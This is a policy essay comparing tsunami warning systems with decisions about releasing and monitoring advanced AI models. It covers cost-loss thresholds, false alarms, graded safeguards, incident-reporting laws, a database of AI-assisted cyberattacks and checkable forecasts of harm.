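A tsunami killed 173 people in Hilo, Hawaii, in 1946, hours after an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands. The disaster led to the creation of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center three years later. In 1960 another tsunami killed 61 people in Hilo. They had received warnings, but the warnings seem to have confused them.

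For decades afterwards, most warnings were false alarms. Associated Press' *False Alarms Plague Pacific Tsunami System*, published soon after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, put the Pacific system's false-alarm rate at about 75%. NOAA's *Tsunamis* gives the same figure and attributes it to the system's reliance on seismometers and coastal tide gauges. This rate is based on warnings, whereas Selva and colleagues counted alert levels at individual places, so the 75% is not comparable with their 53%.

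A 75% false-alarm rate is not obviously too high under the cost-loss rule. It means about one warning in four came before a damaging wave. Four evacuations at $40 million each cost $160 million, so they would be worth the cost if the one real tsunami threatened more than $160 million in preventable losses. But this is an average over the four warnings, so it doesn't show that those with the weakest evidence were worth issuing.

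Even so, unnecessary evacuations were expensive. The 1986 warning caused gridlock in Honolulu's afternoon rush hour. Another in 1994 jammed the morning rush hour and cost $50 million by the state's estimate, or $30 million by the Associated Press's.

In November 2003, after a large earthquake in the Aleutians, the warning centre had data from deep-ocean buoys deployed the year before. The data showed that the wave was harmless, and the centre cancelled its warning within about an hour. The wave that reached Hawaii was an inch high, and the state estimated that not evacuating had saved it $68 million.

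This case shows the value of waiting, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a destructive wave is 2% and that a buoy will soon settle the matter. Evacuating now costs $40 million. If officials wait, they evacuate only in the 2% of cases where the buoy detects a destructive wave, but the rushed evacuation costs $60 million and comes too late to prevent 10% of the $4 billion loss:

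0.02 × ($60 million + $400 million) = $9.2 million

Waiting is much cheaper. But if the delay made half of the loss unavoidable, waiting would cost 0.02 × ($60 million + $2 billion), or $41.2 million, and officials should evacuate at once. The decision depends on whether the next evidence will arrive in time to act on it.

The buoys may not be the only reason for the later improvement. Gerard Fryer, a geophysicist at the Pacific centre, told the Star-Advertiser after Japan's 2011 tsunami that the false-alarm rate had fallen a great deal and that current methods would have made the 1986 and 1994 warnings unnecessary. He attributed this mainly to instruments that record the very low frequencies of great earthquakes, and said that buoy data had not changed any recent decision.

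After the 2025 warning, Richard Wiens, an editor at the news site Honolulu Civil Beat, argued that people should not call such warnings false alarms, because the danger was real when experts issued them. Under the cost-loss rule, he is right up to a point, since a warning can be the right decision even if nothing happens. But a centre could excuse any amount of overwarning this way. A fairer test is whether a destructive wave arrived on about a quarter of the occasions when the centre put the chance of one at, say, 25%.

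### Does crying wolf cost lives?

A false alarm may also have a later cost, if people trust the next warning less. Call this cost *D*. It arises only when the warning turns out to be false, so the expected cost of warning becomes *C* + (1 − *p*) × *D*, and the rule becomes

warn when *p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*L* + *D*)

In the Hawaiian example, if each false alarm does $40 million of later harm, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. If it does $400 million, the threshold rises to 10%. The size of *D* therefore matters a great deal, and most research on it concerns tornadoes.

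The best evidence for a "cry wolf" effect comes from the economists Simmons and Sutter. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, they compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Longer warning times and fewer false alarms affected casualties about equally. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not save lives by reducing one kind of error if doing so increased the other.

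That study measured casualties but not how people responded to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people soon after a tornado warning about what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter or other protective action, but they did not seem to know that their warnings were less reliable. A county's actual ratio did not predict how frequent its residents thought false alarms were. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had ratios above 50%. It is hard to see how false alarms could make people complacent if people don't notice them, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

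Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. But the false-alarm ratios in these counties averaged almost 90%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. The surveys therefore offer little evidence about how people behave where warnings are usually right.

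Missed alarms damage trust too. Lim and colleagues report that *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both kinds of error lowered trust in the weather service, and that people with less trust were less willing to respond to future warnings. A centre that warned less readily to protect its reputation might therefore damage it through missed alarms.

The evidence suggests that *D* is probably above zero but small for any single false alarm. In a county where 15 of 20 warnings were false, one more false warning raises the false-alarm ratio only from 75% to 76%. These results may not transfer well to tsunamis. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, while a coastal evacuation can take most of a day, and people may experience only a few evacuations in a lifetime.

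### Costs and losses for an AI developer

For an AI model, acting on a warning can mean delaying the release, restricting who can use it or adding safeguards. The cost, *C*, includes the developer's lost revenue and the benefits users miss, including defenders who would have used the model to repair software. The loss, *L*, is the harm that acting would prevent. OpenAI weighed these kinds of costs and losses when it staged the release of GPT-2, as did Anthropic when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public.

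The rule is hard to apply mainly because estimates of *L* differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a delay costs $100 million. If it would prevent a $1 billion loss, the developer should delay when the probability of harm exceeds 10%. The threshold falls to 1% for a $10 billion loss and 0.1% for a $100 billion loss. Two people who agree that the probability is 0.5% could therefore disagree about whether to delay the release.

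Someone who considers all three figures equally likely should use their average, $37 billion, which gives a threshold of about 0.3%. The highest figure accounts for most of that average, so this method favours caution. It is also easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to stop a release can imagine a larger catastrophe, and a developer that wants to go ahead can exclude the worst case as absurd.

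The probability is uncertain as well. A threshold of 0.3% is not much use if honest estimates of *p* run from 0.01% to 3%.

Even when everyone agrees on the numbers, a developer may choose a different threshold from the one that is best for society. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $60 million in profit and its users $40 million in benefits, but could prevent a $10 billion loss. Counting everyone's costs, the threshold is $100 million ÷ $10 billion, or 1%. But if lawsuits and damage to its reputation would cost the developer only 5% of that loss, its own threshold is $60 million ÷ $500 million, or 12%. At any probability between 1% and 12%, the developer would expect to profit from a release that is bad for society.

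The developer can also be too cautious. If it had to pay for all the harm, its threshold would be 0.6%, because it would still ignore the users' $40 million. It would then hold back some models that society would be better off having.

At present the bias towards release seems more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that other people bear much of the harm from AI and that legal liability for it remains unclear, partly because responsibility is divided among those who develop, adapt, deploy and use a model. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. Competition also makes delay less effective. If a rival will release an equally capable model in a month, holding a model back for three months prevents at most one month of harm. *L* is then smaller for each company acting alone than for all of them acting together, which is an argument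 for common rules.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice about when to regulate, which Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

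The main argument for acting early is that the best models improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A government that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts will act years after getting it. By then, developers may have published the weights of dangerous models, which can't be undone. The evidence may also never become conclusive, because developers keep much of it to themselves.

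The case for waiting is that a government can easily regulate the wrong thing. Some existing rules, for example, require stricter risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A dangerous model could therefore fall below a threshold that made sense when officials set it. Waiting would have given them a better idea of what to measure.

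Waiting is valuable only if better evidence will arrive while a government can still act on it, as the buoy data did in 2003. A government therefore has more reason to wait when harms grow gradually and visibly, as with ordinary fraud, because officials can count cases and adjust. It has more reason to act early when one release could do irreversible damage. The choice also depends on how easily the government can reverse its measure. A rule that lapses after two years unless lawmakers renew it is less likely to become entrenched than a permanent one.

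Governments can also act early in ways that produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on policymakers to set up reporting by the leading developers that would help researchers understand the risks. Such reporting is much less disruptive than delaying a model, so even a low probability of harm can justify it. But reports don't stop an attack, and a government that required only reporting would still be putting off measures that could.

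### Graded warnings

A warning can trigger different actions at different probabilities of harm. Closing a beach is far less disruptive than evacuating a city, so it makes sense at a much lower probability. Selva and colleagues suggest that authorities could choose a different percentile for each action, such as evacuating people, making an industrial plant safe or automatically shutting off supply lines.

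The same approach works for AI, but each stronger response needs its own justification. What matters is its extra cost compared with the extra loss that it prevents. The figures below are invented:

| Response | Total cost | Loss prevented if the harm comes | Threshold for taking this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor accounts more closely | $2 million | $2 billion | 0.1% |
| Also limit risky functions to vetted users | $50 million | $5 billion | 1.6% |
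| Hold back the release | $500 million | $6 billion | 45% |

Withholding the model would cost $450 million more than vetting users and prevent only $1 billion more in losses, so it would be worth the extra cost only if the chance of harm were above 45%. If attackers often got past the vetting, so that it prevented only $2.5 billion in losses, that threshold would fall to about 13%. A developer therefore needs to know how well its safeguards work to choose sensibly between restricting a model and withholding it.

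Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers took a middle step, releasing new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI later did much the same with GPT-6 Astra. Developers of open-weight models have fewer middle steps available.

Graded levels can still produce abrupt changes if a small difference in the evidence moves an event to the next level. After an earthquake in the Aegean Sea in October 2020, early estimates of the magnitude varied around 7.0, a boundary in the Italian warning centre's decision matrix. Selva and colleagues calculated that crossing that boundary would have raised the number of places on alert from 297 to 1,107. A probabilistic forecast avoids this jump because it accounts for uncertainty in the magnitude. Capability thresholds for AI have the same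 weakness when a slightly different test result would trigger a much stronger response.

### Who forecasts and who decides

Tsunami forecasters often add a safety margin to the expected wave height to reduce missed alarms. Selva and colleagues object that this mixes science with politics, because the margin reflects a judgement about whether false or missed alarms are worse and doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Tsunami scientists have no special authority to make that judgement, and officials who receive the forecast can't tell how much caution it already includes.

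They propose that scientists give the probability of each wave height and that a public authority decide in advance which percentile triggers which alert. During the emergency, the centre would apply the rule automatically. Building codes already work this way in earthquake zones, where seismologists estimate the probability of different levels of shaking and public officials decide which level buildings must withstand.

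When AI developers say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, they mix their estimate of how likely it is with their level of caution. They could put the chance at 2% or at 60%, and outsiders can't tell which, or how much evidence the developers would need to rule it out.

One organisation also does most of the work:

| Job | Tsunami warning, with the jobs separated | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
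| Assess the source event | Warning centre | The developer, with some outside evaluators |
| Estimate the probability of harm | Warning centre, at least for wave heights | Often nobody, in numbers |
| Choose the threshold | Public authority, in advance | Mostly the developer, in its safety framework |
| Decide whether the evidence meets it | A rule agreed in advance | Mostly the developer |
| Act | Civil defence, ports and the public | Mostly the developer |

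Governments have begun to take on some of these jobs. Bengio and colleagues note that some regulations define unacceptable risks and attach legal consequences to them. But they report that no established way exists to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. The company that profits from the release therefore usually decides how much risk other people should bear.

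Leaving part of the work with developers makes sense because they know their models best and can change a safeguard in days. Governments may also be biased, because many see AI as a matter of national strength and may tolerate more risk to stay ahead of a rival. A threshold chosen by a public authority would be more legitimate, but not necessarily more cautious.

A full separation also requires AI evaluators to give the authority a probability of harm. If they supply only a test result, the authority has to judge both how likely harm is and how much risk to accept. Independent forecasters could estimate the likelihood, but experts disagree widely about AI-enabled epidemics, which suggests that the authority would receive a very broad range of estimates.

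The authority could decide how much risk is acceptable without that forecast. It could set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, and decide how to respond if the risk exceeds it, before any developer has a finished model and a launch date to defend.

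## Observation networks in the ocean and for AI after release

A limit on acceptable risk is of little use unless someone measures what happens after the source event. For tsunamis, instruments between the earthquake and the coast take these measurements. Forecasters use the readings to correct the first estimate while people can still act, and modellers use the records to improve later forecasts. AI monitoring has only partial equivalents of these instruments.

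### The Indian Ocean in 2004

On 26 December 2004, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake ruptured the sea floor off Sumatra. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected it within minutes and issued a bulletin 15 minutes after it began. The centre estimated the magnitude at 8.0, which corresponds to about one forty-fifth of the energy actually released, and correctly told Pacific countries that they were not in danger. It raised the estimate to 8.5 about an hour after the earthquake. But it had no deep-ocean instruments in the Indian Ocean to measure the wave, and no regional system for warning the surrounding countries. Its staff learned of the disaster from news reports. Bernard, Meinig and colleagues report in *50 Years of PMEL Tsunami Research and Development* that the disaster killed more than 230,000 people and displaced 1.7 million in 14 countries.

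The first waves reached north-western Sumatra within 20 minutes (Civil Beat, 2025), so offshore instruments could have done little for the people there. In Sri Lanka, about 1,600 kilometres from the epicentre, the waves arrived after about two hours and killed more than 30,000 people. A buoy that the waves reached in half an hour would have left roughly 90 minutes to warn people there.

Detection worked in 2004, but almost everything that should have followed it was missing. Even with a buoy reading, clearing the beaches would have required someone responsible for warning Sri Lanka, an official there to answer the phone on a Sunday morning, and a way to get the message from the capital to the villages.

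Governments then built much of what had been missing. According to Bernard and colleagues, two US agencies received $40 million to strengthen the country's warning system, and NOAA helped set up an interim service for the Indian Ocean. Australia, India and Indonesia now issue the region's forecasts. The National Data Buoy Center's *Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis (DART®) Description* records that the US network grew from six buoys to 39 by March 2008. The international network, which includes other countries' buoys, has more than 72.

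### What a reading in mid-ocean adds

The first deep-ocean pressure recorders were no use for warnings because they stored their readings until a ship collected them. They recorded several tsunamis in the late 1980s, and researchers used the records to test whether a computer model could have forecast the flooding. The results were promising enough for NOAA to develop a version that reported by satellite. The same kind of gauge can therefore be used for research or for warnings, depending on how soon its data reach a forecaster.

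After 2004, people proposed many other ways to detect tsunamis, including satellites, radar and underwater microphones. Bernard and colleagues compared them against five requirements. An instrument had to measure the wave's height over time, to within half a centimetre and at least once a minute, with processing finished in two minutes and the data available within five minutes. Only the pressure recorder met all five requirements. Bernard and colleagues helped to develop it, so they are not neutral judges, but the requirements follow from what a forecaster needs during an emergency.

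Buoy data helped Hawaii avoid an evacuation in 2003 and prepare for a real tsunami in 2011, when water flooded parts of every island and nobody died. The buoys' long-term benefit is the records they collect. By 2011, they had measured more than 40 tsunamis. NOAA credits these data with speeding up the testing of models that can forecast flooding in coastal communities with 80% accuracy.

An instrument that measures a tsunami directly works even when forecasters have misunderstood the source. The 2022 eruption in Tonga confused warning centres because their procedures started from earthquakes. Bernard and colleagues report that NOAA's researchers used the available buoy data in an experimental system to produce numerical estimates of the threat to Pacific coasts during the event. The researchers did not need to know what had displaced the water. Observing AI after release can likewise reveal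 dangers that capability evaluations miss because nobody thought to test for them, and this is probably the best argument for doing it.

The position of an instrument matters as much as its accuracy. Laura Kong, who directs the International Tsunami Information Center in Honolulu, told Civil Beat that only two places between the western Pacific and Hawaii have coastal gauges that can check a forecast of wave height at the shore. One is French Frigate Shoals, and a wave that reaches it is an hour or less from Kauai, which is too late to change an evacuation plan. Mid-ocean instruments also don't solve the problem of a tsunami that starts close to land. The National Research Council's *Tsunami Warning and Preparedness* (2011) found that the larger buoy network had improved detection and forecasts, but that the US system still could not cope with such a tsunami.

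### Keeping the instruments working

Deep-ocean buoys break their moorings, get caught in fishing nets and are stolen. In 2011, the US division that maintained them had about $12 million a year and spent half of it chartering a ship for the annual repair voyage, according to Civil Beat's *Broken Buoys Create Gaps in Hawaii Tsunami Warning System* (2011). Crews cannot work in the North Pacific in winter, so a buoy that failed just after the voyage stayed broken for a year. The division said 85% of the buoys were working, but HeraldNet's *U.S. tsunami warning system unreliable, report finds* cites a National Research Council finding that 30% or more had been out of service at any given time.

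The situation in late 2026 looks similar. The National Data Buoy Center's *Maintenance Schedule* (2026), updated on 17 November, lists one tsunami buoy as adrift. At seven other tsunami stations, crews are due to deploy a buoy instead of exchanging one, which suggests that no working buoy is there now. If so, at least eight of 39 stations, or about 21%, lack a working buoy. Crews are scheduled to start visiting these stations in March 2027 but won't reach three of them until June. NOAA is partway through replacing its 20-year-old equipment with $30 million that the Biden administration set aside in 2024.

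Whether the buoys are worth the money depends on how often large tsunamis occur. NOAA cites a study by Jin and Lin that estimated the benefit to one region at between $2.8 million and $90 million a year. The low figure assumes that the buoys prevent 7% of the damage from a tsunami that comes once in 500 years, and the high figure that they prevent 45% from one that comes once in 100 years. These two assumptions account for the whole range:

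(45% ÷ 7%) × (500 ÷ 100) ≈ 32, and $90 million ÷ $2.8 million ≈ 32

NOAA also says better forecasts have spared Hawaii at least three unnecessary evacuations, saving about $200 million in total. Avoiding one evacuation saves about $67 million, which would cover more than five years of maintenance at the 2011 budget. But Gerard Fryer of the Pacific centre attributed the drop in false alarms mostly to better seismic instruments, so the buoys may account for only part of that saving.

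Seismic stations also depend on continued funding. In September 2025, NOAA told the Alaska Earthquake Center that it had no money to renew a grant of about $300,000 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Demands Answers After NOAA Cancels Funding for Real-Time Tsunami Alerts*). The grant kept nine remote stations running, some of which had monitored the Aleutians and the Bering Sea for decades. The centre expected its data feeds to NOAA to stop in mid-November (Alaska Public Media, *NOAA cancels funding for data collection crucial to tsunami warning systems*). The University of Alaska then paid to keep the stations running through January (OPB, *Nine Alaska seismic stations to go dark in January*, 2025). In April 2026, NOAA announced a new agreement that funds all nine (NOAA, 2026).

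The grant was about what NOAA's 2011 budget allowed for maintaining one buoy ($12 million ÷ 39, or roughly $310,000). It is hard to believe that nine stations near one of the Pacific's most dangerous faults were worth less than that. A funding agency can easily make this mistake because the saving appears in this year's budget, while the harm may not appear for decades.

A much larger network was also nearly dismantled in 2026. The Ocean Observatories Initiative has more than 900 instruments off the coasts of the United States and Greenland. It cost $386 million to build and costs about $48 million a year to run, excluding ships (Hammerschlag, 2026, *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation’s coastlines*). In May, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would remove most of the network by 2027. Senators from both parties objected (Vergano, 2026, *Trump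 administration reverses course on plan to dismantle ocean monitoring network*). On 18 June, NSF halted all further removals and promised to reinstall the array it had already removed off Oregon and Washington (NSF, *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative*).

Two underwater gliders returned to sea in July. *Northwest’s yanked ocean observatories start to return to sea* (Ryan, 2026) reports that researchers planned to put back two of the moorings in October and four more in spring 2027. The network's long-term future is still undecided. In August the foundation used NSF's *Request for Input on Future Ocean Observing Priorities* to ask the public what it should observe and how.

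| Network | Main purpose | Yearly cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA's tsunami buoys | Warning | About $12 million (2011) | 39 stations, at least eight apparently without a working buoy |
| Nine Alaskan seismic stations | Warning | About $300,000 | Funded again since April |
| Ocean Observatories Initiative | Research | About $48 million, plus ships | Removal halted, one array only partly back in the water |

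The removal did not weaken tsunami warnings the way losing the Alaskan stations would have. The moorings off Oregon and Washington mainly measure conditions such as temperature and oxygen, although mariners also use their reports of dangerous waves. A separate sea-floor cable that records earthquakes was never part of the plan. But researchers need about 30 years of unbroken data to identify a change in the climate, and the removal interrupted their record after ten.

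### What AI monitors can record

No single instrument measures how a dangerous AI capability spreads. Several sources each record part of it.

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' misuse reports | Accounts that a company caught and banned | Misuse the company missed, other companies' models, and usually the final harm |
| Usage data | How many people use a service, and for what | What users do with the answers |
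| Decoy servers | Attempted attacks, including failed ones | Usually, whether the attacker used AI |
| Incident databases | Cases that someone published | Everything unpublished |
| Legally required reports | Serious incidents that a developer knows about | Smaller harms, and harms the developer never hears of |

Decoy servers are the closest equivalent to an ocean buoy. They sit where attacks pass, record attempts whether or not victims report them, and provide data within hours, as GreyNoise's and Amazon's did during the PHP emergency. Usage data, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, come from much nearer the source.

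California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, one of two sets of legal rules that now require reports, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents are deaths and injuries that result from the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer would normally have nothing to report if a criminal used its public chatbot to shut down a small-town clinic.

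The European Union's threshold is lower. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for several other kinds of harm. The clinic's case might have to be reported, but only if the developer learned that its model had played a part.

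So far, outsiders can learn little from either California's or the EU's reporting system. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and its first anonymised annual summary is not due until 2027. The EU also treats what companies submit as confidential. The rules should help regulators respond to emergencies, but they will be less useful to forecasters who want to know how often ordinary harms occur.

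### 289 reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public database of cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 entries, drawn from 240 sources. Each entry covers one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has described.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
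| 2023 | 5 | None |
| 2024 | 27 | None |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Every entry in the database has a grade for the strength of the evidence that AI was involved. "Confirmed" (146 cases) means that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator has stated that AI was involved, with evidence such as recovered prompts or a recording. One example is the deepfake video call used to defraud the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. "Strong" (110 cases) means that a credible investigator inferred AI involvement from traces, such as comments in malicious code that read as if a language model had written them. "Suspected" (33 cases) means that the evidence is thin or second-hand, as in a 2023 report of a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice.

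At the 2026 rate, the year would end with about 200 reported attacks, two and a half times the 2025 total. This does not show that attacks grew that much. The site itself warns that it counts published reports, and an attack enters the database only after passing through several filters:

reported attacks = actual attacks × share noticed × share linked to AI × share published

If the number of attacks had stayed the same while each of the three shares rose by 36%, the number of reports would still have grown by a factor of about 2.5 (1.36³). Such a rise is quite possible in a year when AI hacking was constantly in the news. A few publishers can also affect the totals. At least eight of the 27 entries for 2024 come from two OpenAI disclosures, in February and October.

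The change in what the AI did is more convincing, because more publicity would raise the number of reports without necessarily changing the share in which AI carried out some of the attack itself. That share was 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. Investigators may prefer to write about the most striking cases, which could explain part of the increase, but a rise from none in 2024 to 79 in 2026 is difficult to explain by that preference alone. Even so, a human did most of the work in 197 of the 289 cases, and AI ran the attack on its own in only 25.

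The database therefore provides good evidence that at least 146 attacks involved AI, but nobody knows whether the true number is 500 or 50,000. It also rarely includes failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. SaferAI's ransomware model was more sensitive to that rate than to any other figure.

Attribution is also weak. Only 57 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers, while 201 were reported by one and 31 are known only from another incident database. A human can write code that looks machine-made, and a careful attacker can remove the traces of AI. Fraudulent emails provide even less evidence, because good writing no longer indicates whether a person or a machine wrote them.

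The entries name a model in 119 cases and none in the other 170. The missing names matter most for open-weight models, because a company that hosts a model can search its own logs and confirm the misuse, but nobody keeps such logs for a copy on a criminal's computer. A count of incidents by model will therefore tend to overstate the danger of closed models relative to open-weight ones. This bias should grow as criminals move to models they can download.

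Self-reporting creates a similar problem among the closed models. A developer with a large investigations team will find and publish more misuse than a careless competitor, so it may look worse. Companies also choose which cases to describe, and have an obvious reason to prefer those in which they stopped the attacker. Regulators could reduce this bias by having outside auditors inspect a random sample of suspicious accounts at each company, including cases the company chose not to publish.

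Finally, reports arrive late, so the latest months can look quieter than they were. If a security firm describes an October attack in February and the database lists it under October, the October total rises four months afterwards. Epidemiologists correct for the same delay in disease reports by dividing the number of cases reported so far by the share usually reported within that time. If 60% of attacks are normally reported within three months, a count of 12 after three months suggests an eventual total of about 20.

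### A forecast that can be checked

A developer could publish a forecast of harm when it releases a model. To be useful later, the forecast needs to specify a particular harm, its usual frequency, an end date, a probability and the data source that will be used to check the outcome. It also needs fixed update dates, so that the developer cannot revise it only when the news is good.

Suppose that a developer is about to publish the weights of a model with strong hacking skills, and that the country's health ministry keeps a register of cyberattacks on hospitals and clinics. With invented numbers, the forecast might look like this:

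| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Harm | A cyberattack that forces a hospital or clinic to cancel appointments for at least a day |
| Baseline | 40 in 2026, or 20 in an average half-year |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Probability | 19% that there will be more than 30 |
| Data source | The ministry's register, as it stands on 30 September 2027 |
| Updates | 1 May and 1 August |

The 19% comes from two scenarios. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the release will make no difference and a 40% chance that it will raise the rate by half, from 20 attacks to 30. If attacks happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of separate events. The chance of more than 30 is then about 1% in the first scenario and 45% in the second:

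0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 45% ≈ 19%

By 1 May, the register shows 16 attacks from January to March. The developer expected 10 if the model made no difference and 15 if it raised the rate. A count of 16 is about 4.4 times as likely in the second case, so the chance that the rate has risen goes from 40% to 75%. To pass 30, the country now needs at least 15 more attacks by the end of June. The chance of that is 8% at the old rate and 53% at the higher one:

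0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 53% ≈ 42%

The update changes the probabilities of the two scenarios, as the first buoy reading does in a tsunami forecast. The developer cannot recall the model, but the health ministry can still respond to the higher probability by paying for urgent repairs or telling clinics to copy their records offline. It could have agreed in advance to take these steps if the probability reached 40%.

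The example counts every attack on a hospital, whether or not anyone can prove that AI was involved. This avoids the attribution problem and keeps publicity about AI from changing the count. However, the total might rise for some other reason, such as a war or a rival's model. A count from *AI Hacking Incidents* would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so a careful forecaster might publish both counts.

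The Poisson formula also gives too narrow a range, because attacks cluster. One flaw in a program that every clinic uses could close ten clinics in a night, so more than 30 attacks would be less surprising than the formula implies, even if the new model had no effect. The forecaster should widen the range to allow for this.

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 19% was right. Outsiders could judge developers' probabilities only after a few years of such forecasts, covering every major release and several kinds of harm. Judging them would be slow for ransomware and impossible for engineered pandemics, where forecasters would have to predict earlier steps that do happen instead, such as attempts to order dangerous DNA without passing the supplier's checks.

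### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Collecting this information means watching people, and a developer that looks for misuse has to analyse private conversations, most of them innocent. A national total is enough to score the forecast, so nobody outside the company or the ministry has to see a transcript or a patient's name. Totals for small areas need more care, since "one attack in this county" may identify the only clinic there. Decoy servers avoid most of the privacy problem because they have no genuine users. But a government could easily turn a system for catching hackers into one for watching critics, and publishing only totals would not prevent that. The law would have to limit what companies keep and for how long.

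Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Hospitals fear lawsuits if they disclose an attack, developers fear bad publicity, and investigators do not want to tip off criminals. Aviation has dealt with similar fears for decades. US pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, with some protection from penalties, and NASA publishes the reports without names. An AI version could keep the details private and publish quarterly totals. California's annual summary is a start, but a yearly total covering only near-catastrophes would come too late and include too few cases to update a forecast like the one above.

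Cost seems the weakest of the three objections, at least for basic monitoring. A public database built from published reports is cheap. A hospital register costs more, and much of the work falls to clinic staff who are already short of time, so the form should require little more than the date, the length of the disruption and the services affected. The benefits are hard to estimate in advance, as they were for the buoys. Still, if monitoring lets a ministry make one decision about emergency repairs a month earlier, the savings may cover several years of running costs.

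The value of the money also depends on when it is spent. The forecast in the example relies on knowing that there were 40 attacks in 2026. A country that sets up its register only after a dangerous model is public will have no earlier count to compare with the new one, and it cannot go back and collect one.
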